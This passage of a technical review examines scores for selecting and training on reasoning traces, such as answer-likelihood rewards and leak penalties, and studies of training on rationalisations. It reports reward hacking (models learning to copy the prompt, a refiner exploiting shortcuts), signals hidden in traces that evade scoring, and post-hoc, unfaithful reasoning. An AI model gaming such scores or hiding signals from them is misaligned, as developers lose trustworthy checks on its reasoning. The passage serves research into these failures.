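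The third network has no exact counterpart here, because a written trace has no unselected words to inspect. A developer could instead have another model reword each trace before scoring it. Rewording would remove a signal hidden in the punctuation, but not one hidden in the choice of facts, such as the colours in the beer reviews. Scoring the answer a second time with an unrelated model would help with both kinds of signal, because that model would not have learned the code.

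### Choosing among samples and training on the score

How much these gaps matter depends on how a developer uses the score. Selection can only pick from traces the writer has already produced. If one trace in 10,000 contains a working code, a batch of 16 has a 0.16% chance of including one. Reinforcement learning changes the writer, making whatever earned a high score more likely. If each update doubled the odds of the code, it would appear in most traces after 14 updates.

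*DialoGPT* (2019) compares two uses of the likelihood of the message given the reply, in a model trained for conversation. It reranks sampled replies by this likelihood, much as Li and colleagues had done, and also tests it as a reward in reinforcement learning. The reward rose steadily, but training easily ended in a model that just repeated the message.

*SAGE* (2025) reports the same behaviour in models trained to rewrite search queries. Search systems already did well with the original query, so a model could earn a high reward by copying it, and the models quickly learned to do so. The developers added a fixed penalty for copying.

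Training on a reconstruction reward doesn't always increase repetition of the prompt. After reinforcement learning with FLIP, the model that Wang and colleagues studied repeated the whole prompt in 2.3% of responses, down from 5.3%, and part of it in 20.3%, down from 29.3%. Paraphrasing hardly changed. They suggest that repetition gets little reward under FLIP because the guessing model treats a restated prompt as more text to summarise. The likelihood in *DialoGPT* rewards an exact copy much more directly. The question term has the same form as that likelihood, so *DialoGPT* is the closer precedent.

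Selection is also unsafe when the gap is common. Wang and colleagues tested a crude score that measures word overlap between the instruction and the response itself, so a verbatim copy of the instruction gets full marks. With one response per instruction, 54.0% passed a test of following precise instructions. Using the crude score to choose among 16 responses lowered this to 52.3%, whereas using FLIP raised it to 62.5%. On another set of requests, the responses selected by the crude score got steadily worse as the number of candidates grew.

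Repeated selection also becomes a form of training. Suppose one rationalisation in 40 copies both the question and the answer, and such a trace is always selected when it appears. With 16 candidates per question, copies make up 33% of the selected traces. If the model learns to produce copies at that rate, they make up 99.8% of the traces selected in the second round. Real training wouldn't reproduce the proportions so exactly, but a developer who repeats the procedure should read a sample of the selected traces after each round.

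### Whether the reasoning led to the answer

A trace can have a high answer term even if its writer reached the answer some other way. This mismatch isn't a defect in training data if the derivation is sound, but it becomes a problem if people later read the trained model's own traces as an account of how it decided.

Yu and colleagues tested whether training a model on correct answers makes its answers depend more on its reasoning. They cut the model's reasoning short at successive points, made it answer immediately, and compared the probability of its final answer at each point with the probability after the full reasoning. If the two are the same from the start, the reasoning had no effect. They call the average difference causal importance.

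One study trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks with rewards based only on the answer. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks, and sufficiency, the study's measure of whether the reasoning stands on its own, fell on 17. Both reliably rose only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both measures ended near zero, models trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well as models trained to reason. On the other tasks, the models trained to reason were clearly more accurate. Rewarding only the answer therefore produces causally important reasoning on some tasks but does not guarantee it.

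Training on good traces can raise causal importance. For eight tasks where it was very low, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning on explanations that a stronger model had written as if teaching a student. With 64 explanations, causal importance ended at about 0.4 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.05 without them. This is a reason to select training traces carefully, but the combined score can't confirm the result because it evaluates a finished trace before training. The model may afterwards learn to reach the answer directly and write the trace anyway.

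In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models for signs of reasoning after the fact. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. Each model answered every question ten times. They flagged a pair if a model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question.

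The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4% for Claude Haiku 3.5, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Newer models may differ. The cause is uncertain, because a question's wording might change which facts a model recalls. But the researchers could partly detect the leaning in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began, which supports the view that some of the reasoning came after the decision.

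In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was first asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it often answered no again, this time on the grounds that comparing places on different continents makes no sense. A check of the final answer would discard the second trace and keep the first, which names both places and gives a valid reason. The model's tendency to answer no shows only when the question is reversed, so a developer who scored the first trace alone would miss it.

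## Other ways to penalise a leak

The combined score fails to penalise a trace that copies both the question and the answer. Researchers have tried other penalties, which differ mainly in what the scoring model is given. Some withhold the answer, some withhold the question, and others compare the model's predictions with and without this information. Each penalises some leaks that the question term misses, but also lowers the score of some traces that don't leak the answer.

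### Whether a model would write the trace unaided

A model that sees only the question would assign a low probability to going straight to 83 when factoring 8051. Such steps lower the trace likelihood, log p(z | x). A developer computes it like the answer term, but scores the trace's tokens and leaves the answer out.

The total is a poor guide because it falls with every token. Suppose a 300-token derivation averages −0.3 per token, and a six-token leak totals −7:

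| Trace | Tokens | Total | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | 300 | −90 | −0.30 |
| Leak | 6 | −7 | −1.17 |
| Question quoted, then leak | 54 | −11.8 | −0.22 |

The leak scores 83 higher than the derivation on the total, although the model found its tokens much harder to predict. The derivation scores higher on the mean, but padding can raise a leak's mean. In the third trace, the writer first quotes a 48-token question. Because the model has just read those words, each token scores about −0.1, which raises the trace's mean above the derivation's. Quoting a long question therefore defeats both this penalty and the question term.

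Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, developed a more elaborate penalty of this kind. They train a teacher model that receives a question x with its worked solution y and writes an explanation z. A student model with fixed weights helps to score the explanation. The reward is

R(z) = A(z) − λ · D(z)

A(z) = mean of log p(y token | x, z) + α · (lowest of these values)

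D(z) = mean of the divergences over z + α · (largest of these values)

A(z) is computed with the student and closely resembles the answer term, except that y is a whole worked solution rather than a final answer. D(z) compares the teacher's and student's next-token predictions at each position in the explanation. The teacher has the solution as input, while the student has only the question and the explanation so far. Cetin and colleagues set λ to 3 and α to 0.01.

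The divergence at one position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p_teacher(w) · log [p_teacher(w) / p_student(w)]

summed over every possible next token w. After "8051 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so try", suppose the teacher gives 83 a probability of 0.9 and 7 a probability of 0.1, while the student gives them 0.01 and 0.99. The divergence is 0.9 · log 90 + 0.1 · log 0.101, or about 3.8. If the two models had agreed, it would be zero. Unlike trajectory anchoring, the divergence registers this jump. It is also kinder to unusual wording than the trace likelihood is. When many words would do equally well, the student finds each of them improbable, but so does the teacher, and the divergence stays low.

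### Why the penalty depends on length

Suppose that a single model supplied all the probabilities and that they were consistent with one another. Bayes' rule would then give

log p(z | x, y) − log p(z | x) = log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x)

The left side is how much seeing the answer raises the likelihood of the trace, and the right side is the likelihood lift. The divergences add up to the left side on average over many traces written by the teacher. A copy and a derivation that make the answer equally predictable would therefore have about the same total divergence, and would differ only after dividing by length.

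For example, suppose the answer starts at a log-likelihood of −6, and either a six-token copy of the answer or a 300-token derivation raises it to nearly 0. The total gain is about 6 in both cases, which averages 1 per token for the copy and 0.02 for the derivation. With λ at 3, the copy loses 3 points and the derivation loses 0.06. The penalty therefore falls mainly on traces that convey the answer in very few tokens.

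A copy padded to 300 tokens also has an average divergence of 0.02, so only the largest divergence now distinguishes it from the derivation. If the copy has a single position with a divergence of 6, and the derivation never exceeds 0.5, the full penalty is 0.24 for the copy and 0.075 for the derivation. This 0.165 advantage for the derivation is smaller than the bare answer's 0.18 advantage over the pencil derivation on the answer term, so a well-padded copy could still win. Real models satisfy the equation only roughly, partly because a teacher's style drifts away from the student's during training.

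Cetin and colleagues added the lowest and largest values for a related reason. They argue that without these values, a teacher could write at length just to dilute the penalty for a hard but necessary step. They chose α so that the parts of the reward had similar sizes at the start of training, which implies that the largest divergence in an explanation was then about a hundred times the average.

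### What the teachers' students learned

The teacher was a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters. Cetin and colleagues trained it on fewer than 17,000 mathematics and coding problems, with 64 explanations per problem in each update. They then fine-tuned new students on its unedited explanations. For students of the same size, the results in per cent were:

| Training traces | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | Average |
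|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, edited | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 | 46.6 |
| Teacher, full reward | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| Teacher, no lowest or largest values | 23.3 | 79.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 |
| Teacher, no divergence | 6.7 | 63.8 | 31.8 | 34.1 |

The small teacher's explanations did slightly better than edited traces from DeepSeek-R1, a model almost a hundred times larger. Some of these differences are tiny. AIME has 30 problems and each student attempted them once, so the gap between 23.3% and 20.0% is one problem.

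Removing the divergence had a much clearer effect. The teacher learned to repeat the solution, and its students did worse on all three tests than a model with no such training. Removing the lowest and largest values did less harm, but the explanations filled up with repetitive steps and grew to almost twice the length of the DeepSeek-R1 traces, compared with 39% longer under the full reward.

Another experiment comes closer to choosing among finished traces. Before the reinforcement learning began, the teacher wrote 16 explanations for each problem. Cetin and colleagues ranked each problem's explanations by the reward, grouped them by rank into 16 datasets, so that the first held every problem's top-ranked explanation, and trained a student on each dataset. The correlation between rank and student performance was over 0.89. Training on the top-ranked explanations gave 90% of the improvement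 that the DeepSeek-R1 traces had given. This is good evidence that answer likelihood combined with a leak penalty can identify useful traces, though the experiment doesn't separate their contributions.

The penalty also applies to unexpected text that isn't a leak. DeepSeek-R1 traces with low rewards often included a mention of a calculator or a brief joke, both unlikely under the student model. A more serious problem is that methods new to the student are also unlikely under it. For example, a student that usually tries small primes might give low probability to a derivation that factors 8051 by starting from 90, although that is the idea worth learning. The preference for familiar methods is partly deliberate, because Cetin and colleagues want explanations that make sense given what the student has already learned. It would suit a developer less well if the aim were to teach the student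 methods it never uses.

### Hiding the question

Before the current reasoning models, researchers evaluating written explanations often checked for leaks by hiding the question from a model. If the model can name the answer from the explanation alone, the explanation may just be stating it.

Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) dates from 2020 and builds on this test. As *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) describes it, a model predicts the answer from the question with and without the explanation, and the gain in accuracy measures how much the explanation helps. LAS averages this gain separately for explanations that leak and those that don't, then averages the two results. Suppose 90 explanations that leak raise accuracy by 40 percentage points and 10 that don't leak raise it by 5. The average gain across all 100 is 36.5 points, but LAS is 22.5.

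This reduces the influence of leaks but doesn't remove it, and LAS is undefined when every explanation in a set leaks. LAS also grades a whole set at once, so a developer choosing one trace out of 16 could use only its first step, which checks whether a model can guess the answer from the trace alone.

Chen and colleagues proposed REV as an alternative. For each question they write a vacuous explanation b, which merges the question and answer into one statement, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." The score of an explanation z is

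REV(z) = log p(y | z, b) − log p(y | b)

with a separately trained model for each term. An explanation that only restates the question and answer adds nothing to b, so it should score about zero. One that supplies a relevant fact should score above zero, and one that points to a different answer should score below. On ECQA, the collection of everyday-knowledge explanations, REV did give vacuous explanations low scores, while LAS gave them high ones.

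The weak point is that b already states the answer. If the second model gives the answer a probability of 0.98 after reading b, even a perfect explanation can raise the natural log probability by only 0.02. If it gives 0.6, an explanation can raise it by up to 0.51. The score therefore depends on how poorly the second model uses the answer stated in b.

*RORA* compares these measures on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that each require several facts. The researchers scored the facts that people had supplied, the same facts followed by a statement of the answer, vacuous explanations, and bare statements of the answer:

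| Measure | Facts | Facts and stated answer | Vacuous | Stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA without leak handling | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

The scales differ, so scores are comparable only within a row. Adding a stated answer to good facts should change the score little, and both versions should score higher than the two empty explanations. Only the full RORA score meets both conditions. REV gives its highest score to the bare statement of the answer.

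RORA gets this result by making the leaking words useless to the evaluating model. A small classifier flags the suspicious words, and another model rewrites them once for each possible answer, as though that answer were correct. The evaluator then trains on all the versions, with the correct answer unchanged. "The answer is True" may become "the answer is False" in one version, so those words no longer help. A further penalty pushes the evaluator to rely on evidence that works equally well in every version. The explanation's score is the evaluator's log-likelihood for the correct answer minus that of a model given only the question.

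RORA also ranked explanations written by four language models in the same order as human raters did, but so did the version without leak handling. The leak handling seems to matter only when an explanation leaks.

### Why a complete derivation can fail

The pencil derivation ends with "the total is 6 times £2", so a capable model can answer £12 without seeing the question. A developer who treats that as proof of a leak would fail the derivation for being complete. Yu and colleagues consider much the same property, which they call sufficiency, a merit.

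The strength of the model that reads the trace determines what this test detects. RORA's first stage uses FastText, a simple text classifier that can't multiply 6 by 2. It would flag a stated answer and accept the derivation, but it would also accept "one factor is the largest prime below 89", because it can't work out that prime. A stronger model would flag this paraphrase, but it would also solve the pencil problem and so flag the derivation. A model of medium strength doesn't help much, since finding a prime is at least as hard as multiplying two small numbers.

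### When the answer becomes much easier to predict

Another approach keeps the question in the input and looks for a sudden improvement in the prediction of the answer. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* measures this with perplexity, the exponential of the negative mean log-likelihood per token. Perplexity equals 1 when a model is certain and 4 when it assigns equal probability to four options.

The system trains a refiner, a small Qwen3 model that rewrites a question x as x′ before a separate, frozen model tries to solve it. The refiner never receives the answer, but it can solve the problem itself and slip the result into the new wording. It earns 1 point when the solver is right and loses 1 point when

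perplexity(y | x) / perplexity(y | x′) > 5

A judge model computes both perplexities. In logarithms, this rule is a ceiling of 1.61 on the likelihood lift per token.

The threshold of 5 came from a test in which the researchers inserted answers into some rewritten mathematics questions and left others clean. At a threshold of 1.5, the rule caught 96.3% of the leaks, but 17.2% of the questions it flagged were clean. At 10, only 1.9% of the flagged questions were clean, but the rule missed about half the leaks. A threshold of 5 gave the best balance of the two kinds of error and caught 86.8% of the leaks.

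Unlike a search for the answer's digits, the rule can catch a paraphrase. One test question asks how many real solutions p(p(x)) = 0 has when p(x) = x³ − 3x + 1. The answer is 7, and its perplexity given the original question was 35.81. The researchers tried three additions to the question:

| Addition | Perplexity afterwards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The answer written as 2³ − 1 | 2.05 | 17.5 |
| A statement that the answer is "seven" | 1.10 | 32.6 |
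| A short argument from the three real roots of p, ending in 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 | 1.83 | 19.6 |

In a rewritten question, all three are leaks, since the solver is supposed to do the work. In a reasoning trace, the third outlines a correct derivation. The polynomial p has three real roots, and it takes two of these values three times each and the remaining value once, which makes seven solutions. Yet this argument has a higher ratio than "2³ − 1", so any threshold low enough to reject that leak would also reject the argument.

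The rule also misses leaks when the answer is easy to guess. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so the ratio can't exceed the starting perplexity. On a question with four equally likely options, the ratio is at most 4, which is too low to penalise even a rewrite that says "the answer is B". In the paper's example, rewording "What is 1 + 1?" causes no false alarm because the perplexity falls only from 1.26 to 1.08. But with a starting perplexity of 1.26, no leak on that question could trigger the penalty either.

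When the researchers removed the penalty, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points across three solvers and two mathematics tests. Validation accuracy rose early in training and then declined, which they attribute to the refiner exploiting shortcuts.

### Separating relevance from habit

Some rationalisations contain neither a leak nor an argument. They consist of phrases that a model would write about almost anything. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, devised a score to filter these out while training a model to judge which of two responses people prefer. Here x stands for a request with two responses, and y for the preferred one. A separate model that knows y writes four explanations z, and the researchers keep the one with the highest value of

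−log p(z | x, y) / log p(z)

Both log-likelihoods are negative, so the score is at most zero. It is close to zero when an explanation is likely in its context and unlikely by itself. The first two rows of this invented example show the intended effect. The last column gives the difference log p(z | x, y) − log p(z), which Wang and colleagues use to motivate the score:

| Explanation | log p(z \| x, y) | log p(z) | Score | Difference |
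|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific reasons | −60 | −120 | −0.50 | 60 |
| Generic praise | −40 | −50 | −0.80 | 10 |
| Bare verdict | −0.3 | −6 | −0.05 | 5.7 |
| Request and verdict copied | −2 | −70 | −0.03 | 68 |

The specific reasons score higher than the generic praise on both measures. But the context already contains the verdict, so repeating it is very likely in context and much less likely in isolation. As a result, the ratio ranks the bare verdict far above the specific reasons, while the difference ranks it last because such a short text leaves little room for an increase. Wang and colleagues call the ratio a normalised version of the difference and treat the two as consistent, but they can rank explanations in opposite orders. Their explanation format slightly reduces the risk of rewarding a repeated verdict, since it omits the closing sentence that names the preferred response.

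They describe the difference as a way to find the explanation with the highest posterior probability p(z | x, y). But subtracting log p(z) removes the prior contained in that posterior, which by Bayes' rule leaves log p(x, y | z) minus a constant. If a single consistent model supplied every term, the difference would rank traces exactly as the combined score does with λ = 1 and totals instead of averages. It also has the same weakness, because it ranks the explanation that copies everything first.

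A developer could leave y out of the context and score each trace by log p(z | x) − log p(z). Stating the answer would then bring no automatic advantage, but by Bayes' rule this score ranks traces the same way as the question term.

Wang and colleagues compared using a single explanation with keeping the best of two, four or eight. The resulting judge was least accurate with a single explanation, and keeping the best of eight was little better than the best of four. This supports selecting for relevance, but they did not test whether the score favours explanations that leak.

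### Training a model away from shortcuts

The penalties so far apply to a whole text. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) instead allows some traces to contain bad steps and changes how a model learns from them.

One method starts with difficult problems and expert-written solutions. These solutions skip steps that a human reader can fill in, so a model is first given each solution and expands it into a detailed trace. The expanded traces often contain "rationalization shortcuts", where the model forces a derivation to reach an intermediate result it has already seen. Ordinary fine-tuning would train the student on every token of these traces, including the shortcuts.

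Their method uses the same model in three roles:

- The student sees only the question, and its weights change.
- The teacher has the original weights and sees the expert's full solution.
- The negative reference also has the original weights, but it sees only a list of the solution's intermediate results, with the reasoning between them removed.

The negative reference tends to jump from one result to the next. At each position in a trace, the loss is

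KL(student ‖ teacher) − γ · KL(student ‖ negative reference)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and γ lies between 0 and 1. Minimising this loss pulls the student's predictions towards the teacher's and pushes them away from those of the negative reference.

If γ is 0.5 and the student can match any distribution, the loss at a single position is lowest when the student's probability for each token is proportional to the teacher's probability squared, divided by the negative reference's probability. Suppose that, after "so try", the teacher gives 7 and 83 a probability of 0.5 each, while the negative reference gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss is then lowest when the student gives about 0.9 to 7 and 0.1 to 83, whereas imitating the teacher alone would leave both at 0.5. Where the teacher and the negative reference give the same probabilities, as they probably would for the sum of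 340 and 68, the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher, so a trace isn't penalised for reaching a correct result that follows from the line before.

Mendes and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 417 competition problems that it had failed to solve in 32 attempts each. On new problems, their loss gave better results than ordinary fine-tuning on the same traces, both in single attempts and in the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. Ordinary fine-tuning did better on the training problems, which fits the view that it taught the model shortcuts that don't transfer.

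They also tried writing traces by having the student propose each token and the teacher replace it only if it seems too unlikely given the solution. This keeps the trace closer to what a model would write unaided. The new loss improved single-attempt accuracy less with these traces than with those written by the teacher alone. This would be expected if the loss works by suppressing shortcuts, because the mixed traces should contain fewer of them.

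The method needs a worked solution, because with only a final answer the teacher and the negative reference would get the same text and make the same predictions. The loss would then reduce to ordinary imitation of the teacher, multiplied by 1 − γ. The method also doesn't score finished traces, so a developer can't use it to choose among 16 candidates. They could still use it after selection to limit the damage from shortcuts in the traces they keep.

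### The penalties side by side

Only the reward from Cetin and colleagues both includes a penalty aimed at leaks and has been tested by training students on finished traces of different ranks. The evidence for the other entries below comes from narrower tests or from the arithmetic above.

| Quantity | Model used | Leaks caught | Honest traces wrongly punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question term | Frozen reference model | Bare answers that would fit many questions | Abstract methods, and traces that leave out irrelevant details |
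| Mean trace likelihood | A model that sees only the question | Short leaks and unexplained jumps, unless padding hides them | Unexpected ideas and unusual wording |
| Divergence on the trace | A teacher with the solution and a frozen student without it | Copies that convey the answer in few tokens | Methods or habits of style that the student doesn't expect |
| Answer likelihood without the question, the test behind LAS | A predictor that sees only the trace | Stated answers, and paraphrases if the predictor is strong | Complete derivations |
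| REV | Two trained predictors, both given the answer in a vacuous sentence | Restatements of the question and answer, but not reliably | Good explanations, when the vacuous sentence already settles the answer |
| RORA | A weak classifier, a rewriting model and a trained evaluator | Stated answers and obvious cue words | Explanations whose essential words also happen to signal the answer |
| Perplexity drop | A separate judge model | Stated and paraphrased answers to hard questions | Derivations that make a hard answer clear |
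| Ratio of conditional to unconditional trace likelihood | The model that wrote the traces | None reliably, since it mainly removes generic text | Sound reasoning in standard phrases |
| Contrastive loss | Two frozen copies of the student, with full and partial solutions | Unjustified jumps between known results | Brief but valid steps that the partial solution also makes likely |

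## What training on leaking traces does to a model

Anyone who penalizes leaking assumes that leaking traces make worse training data than derivations do. The results of experiments testing this seem to conflict.

### The same problems with and without the answer

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They had Qwen3-8B write traces for mathematics problems under two prompts. One contained only the problem. The other also gave the answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept traces that ended correctly, and only the 935 problems for which they had a correct trace of each kind. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set, with the same settings, and tested both copies on new problems with no answers in the prompt. Accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs, was:

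| Test | Trained on answer-blind traces | Trained on answer-shown traces | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems, GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| Competition problems, MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| University-level science, Minerva | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| Harder competition problems, AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

Before this training, the model scored 95.2% on MATH-500. Its score therefore stayed at that level after training on answer-blind traces, while training on answer-shown traces reduced ability it already had. The loss on MATH-500 was zero on the easiest of five difficulty levels and about 20 points on the hardest two.

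The answer-shown traces were also shorter, with a median of 18,200 characters compared with 24,700 for the answer-blind traces. To check whether this explained the loss, the researchers cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its answer-shown counterpart and trained a model on the shortened traces. That model scored 95.0%, so length didn't explain the loss.

They repeated the experiment with seven other models, each trained on its own traces. The last column gives the rise, in percentage points, in the share of traces that state the answer within the first fifth once the writer can see it:

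| Model | Before training | Answer-blind | Answer-shown | Rise in answer-first traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.6 | 89.6 | 59.8 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.0 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.2 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 20.8 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 95.4 | 92.2 | 74.6 | 17.9 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 94.4 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79.6 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 88.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 9.3 |
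| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 77.8 | 65.8 | 64.6 | −0.2 |

The further a visible answer shifted the answer toward the start of the traces, the more accuracy the model lost by training on them, with a correlation of 0.96 across eight models. For Llama-Nemotron, the researchers predicted a loss of 17.4 points before training and observed 17.6. The sample is small, however, and six of the results come from single runs. A ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, had the largest shift, but both of its trained versions fell below 5% accuracy, so its results can't be used to test the pattern.

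The loss also appears when a model trains on another model's traces. Qwen3-8B lost 14.8 points with answer-shown traces from Llama-Nemotron and 10.2 with those from GLM. In programming, where the "answer" was a reference solution, the loss was 9.5 points on the MBPP+ test. The mathematics-trained models showed no clear difference on two multiple-choice tests, GPQA Diamond and MMLU. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the tests, which require choosing among options and little derivation.

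### Where the lost accuracy went

The model trained on answer-shown traces lost some accuracy because it more often gave no usable answer. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, this happened on 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the other model. On problems that both models finished, the model trained on answer-shown traces was 9.5 points less accurate. Together, these two differences account for nearly all of the gap.

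The researchers also rescored the same responses under smaller token budgets, counting an answer only if it came within the budget. The gap was widest at about 8,000 tokens. It narrowed as the budget grew but never closed.

On test problems, the model trained on answer-shown traces wrote an average of 17,882 characters, compared with 13,884 for the other model, even though the traces it was trained on were short. Lee and colleagues suggest that it never learned to settle on an unknown answer because it had seen only reasoning that headed for a known one.

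The model trained on leaking traces also wrote answer-first traces more often, even without being shown an answer. Its rate was 48.7%, compared with 36.5% for the model trained on answer-blind traces and 38.7% before training. Problem difficulty doesn't explain the gap between the two trained models, whose rates were still 45.2% and 35.8% on the 387 problems that all three versions solved. Length explains part of it, because the first fifth of a longer trace contains more text. When the researchers looked at a fixed number of characters instead, the gap on those problems shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points. The model did pick up the habit from its training traces, but it's hard to say how strongly.

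### The line that states the answer

Answer-first traces did more damage than the other answer-shown traces. Of the 935 answer-shown traces, 438 were answer-first and 497 were not. A model trained on the first group scored 64.2% on MATH-500, and a model trained on the second scored 86.2%. Models trained on answer-blind traces for the same two groups of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so the difference doesn't come from the problems. Two further runs gave the same ordering, with gaps of 13.2 and 18.0 points.

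The next, more precise test deleted only the line that first stated the answer in each of the 438 answer-first traces. The typical cut was 302 characters, or about 1.4% of the trace. Accuracy after training rose from 64.2% to 88.8%. This is the best evidence that an early statement of the answer is itself harmful, and not just a sign of a bad trace. When selecting traces, a filter or a small edit can recover much of the loss. Neither recovers all of it, since the traces that stated the answer late still produced a model 8.6 points worse than their answer-blind counterparts did.

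Changing the instruction also helped. When the prompt still showed the answer but told the model to derive the result from scratch and reveal it only at the end, the trained model scored 90.7%. That recovers 11.8 of the 16.2 points, or 73%, though the researchers describe it as about two-thirds. Two neutral instructions, with the answer still visible, gave 93.7% and 94.3%. Most of the harm therefore came from the request to argue towards the answer rather than from seeing it. The neutral versions used a slightly different training set-up, in which a single answer-blind run scored 96.2%, so merely seeing the answer may have lowered the score by closer to two points than one.

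The derive-first instruction worked, but in the reverse chain-of-thought study by Peng and colleagues, forbidding a model to reveal the answer barely reduced the model's dependence on it. One possible reason is that "derive it first" gives the model a task, whereas "don't reveal it" only rules something out. The derive-first study also measured accuracy after training, while Peng and colleagues measured anchoring in the traces.

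### Traces the student cannot produce by itself

Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to the distribution that the traces come from. Answer-shown traces are drawn from p(z | x, y), because their writer knows the answer y. Fine-tuning trains the model to produce them from the question x alone, which is all it sees when deployed. The model can memorise y for training problems, but on a new problem it doesn't have y and still follows the form of the traces, naming an answer early and then arguing for it.

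Correctness filtering doesn't reveal the harm this habit does, because the prompt supplied the answer and so every early answer in the training set is right. Suppose a model's first guess is right 40% of the time and its full derivations are right 95% of the time. If training leads it to guess first and then defend the guess on one problem in five, its accuracy falls from 95% to 84% (0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.95). Consistent with this, 74.2% of the trained model's wrong traces were answer-first, compared with 44.7% of its correct ones, though harder problems may also lead to more early guesses.

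Zhou and colleagues, whose ExPO method trains a model on its own rationalisations, describe the same distribution very differently. They see its closeness to the model's own writing as its main advantage. They argue that a training step on a trace improves expected accuracy mainly in proportion to the trace's current probability, so training on a very unlikely trace helps little. Their derivation assumes that training on one trace hardly affects the probability of others. This is a strong assumption, because a model can only generalise if training on one problem changes what it does on others.

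The main difference between the groups is what they compare rationalisations with. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct assigned a much higher likelihood to its own rationalisations than to solutions written by experts. They also acknowledge that rationalisations are less typical of the model than its unaided attempts. A rationalisation can be closer to what the student would write than an expert's proof is, but further from it than the student's own search. Which comparison matters depends on whether the student's own search ever succeeds.

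### Problems the model could not solve

ExPO shows the model a problem and its answer and has it write an explanation. It then trains the model with ordinary reinforcement learning on attempts made without the answer, plus a supervised term that raises the probability of the explanation given only the problem. The supervised term has a weight of only 0.04.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the MATH problems and measured the share of test problems it solved at least once in four attempts. At the two hardest levels, the results in per cent were:

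| Training | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 39 | 2 |
| With expert solutions in the supervised term | 65 | 12 |
| With the model's own rationalisations | 76 | 23 |

Even with 128 attempts, the untrained model solved only 9% of the level 5 problems, so the gain doesn't come only from making rare successes more frequent. The pattern held for five other models with one to eight billion parameters. In separate experiments with direct preference optimisation, rationalisations beat expert solutions in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was a Llama model on MATH with rewritten explanations, where expert solutions led by 53.6% to 50.2%.

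The paper reports no measure of leaking, so these explanations may have leaked a great deal or very little. One explanation, printed in full, contains both a sound derivation and an error. Of six cards, two are red on both sides and one is red on one side, and the question is how likely the other side of a card is to be red if the visible side is red. In its unaided attempt, the model concluded that the probability is 1. In the explanation, it correctly counts five red sides, notes that four of them belong to the all-red cards, and reaches 4/5. It also states that the cards have six sides in total, when they have twelve. It does not use that number in the calculation, so the derivation, which it had failed to find by itself, is still sound.

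### What the theory promises

Zhou and colleagues prove that showing a model the answer makes its traces better on average, and Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, prove a sharper version. Let s(z) be the probability of the correct answer after trace z, and let μ be its average over traces that the model writes unaided. By Bayes' rule,

p(z | x, y) = p(z | x) · s(z) / μ

A trace that makes the answer twice as likely as average therefore becomes twice as common when the model is given the answer. The average of s(z) rises from μ to μ + Var(s)/μ, where Var(s) is the variance of s(z) over unaided traces.

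But s(z) is the answer term without the logarithm, so a lucky assertion counts as a good trace under the theorem. Suppose that, of 1,000 unaided traces, 10 derive the answer and 30 assert it after a lucky guess. The answer has a probability of 0.9 after either kind of trace and 0.01 after the other 960, so s(z) averages 0.0456. Showing the answer raises the share of derivations from 1% to 20% and the share of lucky assertions from 3% to 59%. The average of s(z) rises to about 0.71, mostly because of the added lucky assertions, which explain nothing. If the answer were almost impossible to guess, derivations would increase the most.

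The proof also assumes that a model with the answer in its prompt samples exactly from this distribution. The experiments contradict this, because with the same answer visible, different instructions produced traces that lowered the student's score by between about 1 and 16 points.

### Fifty hard questions

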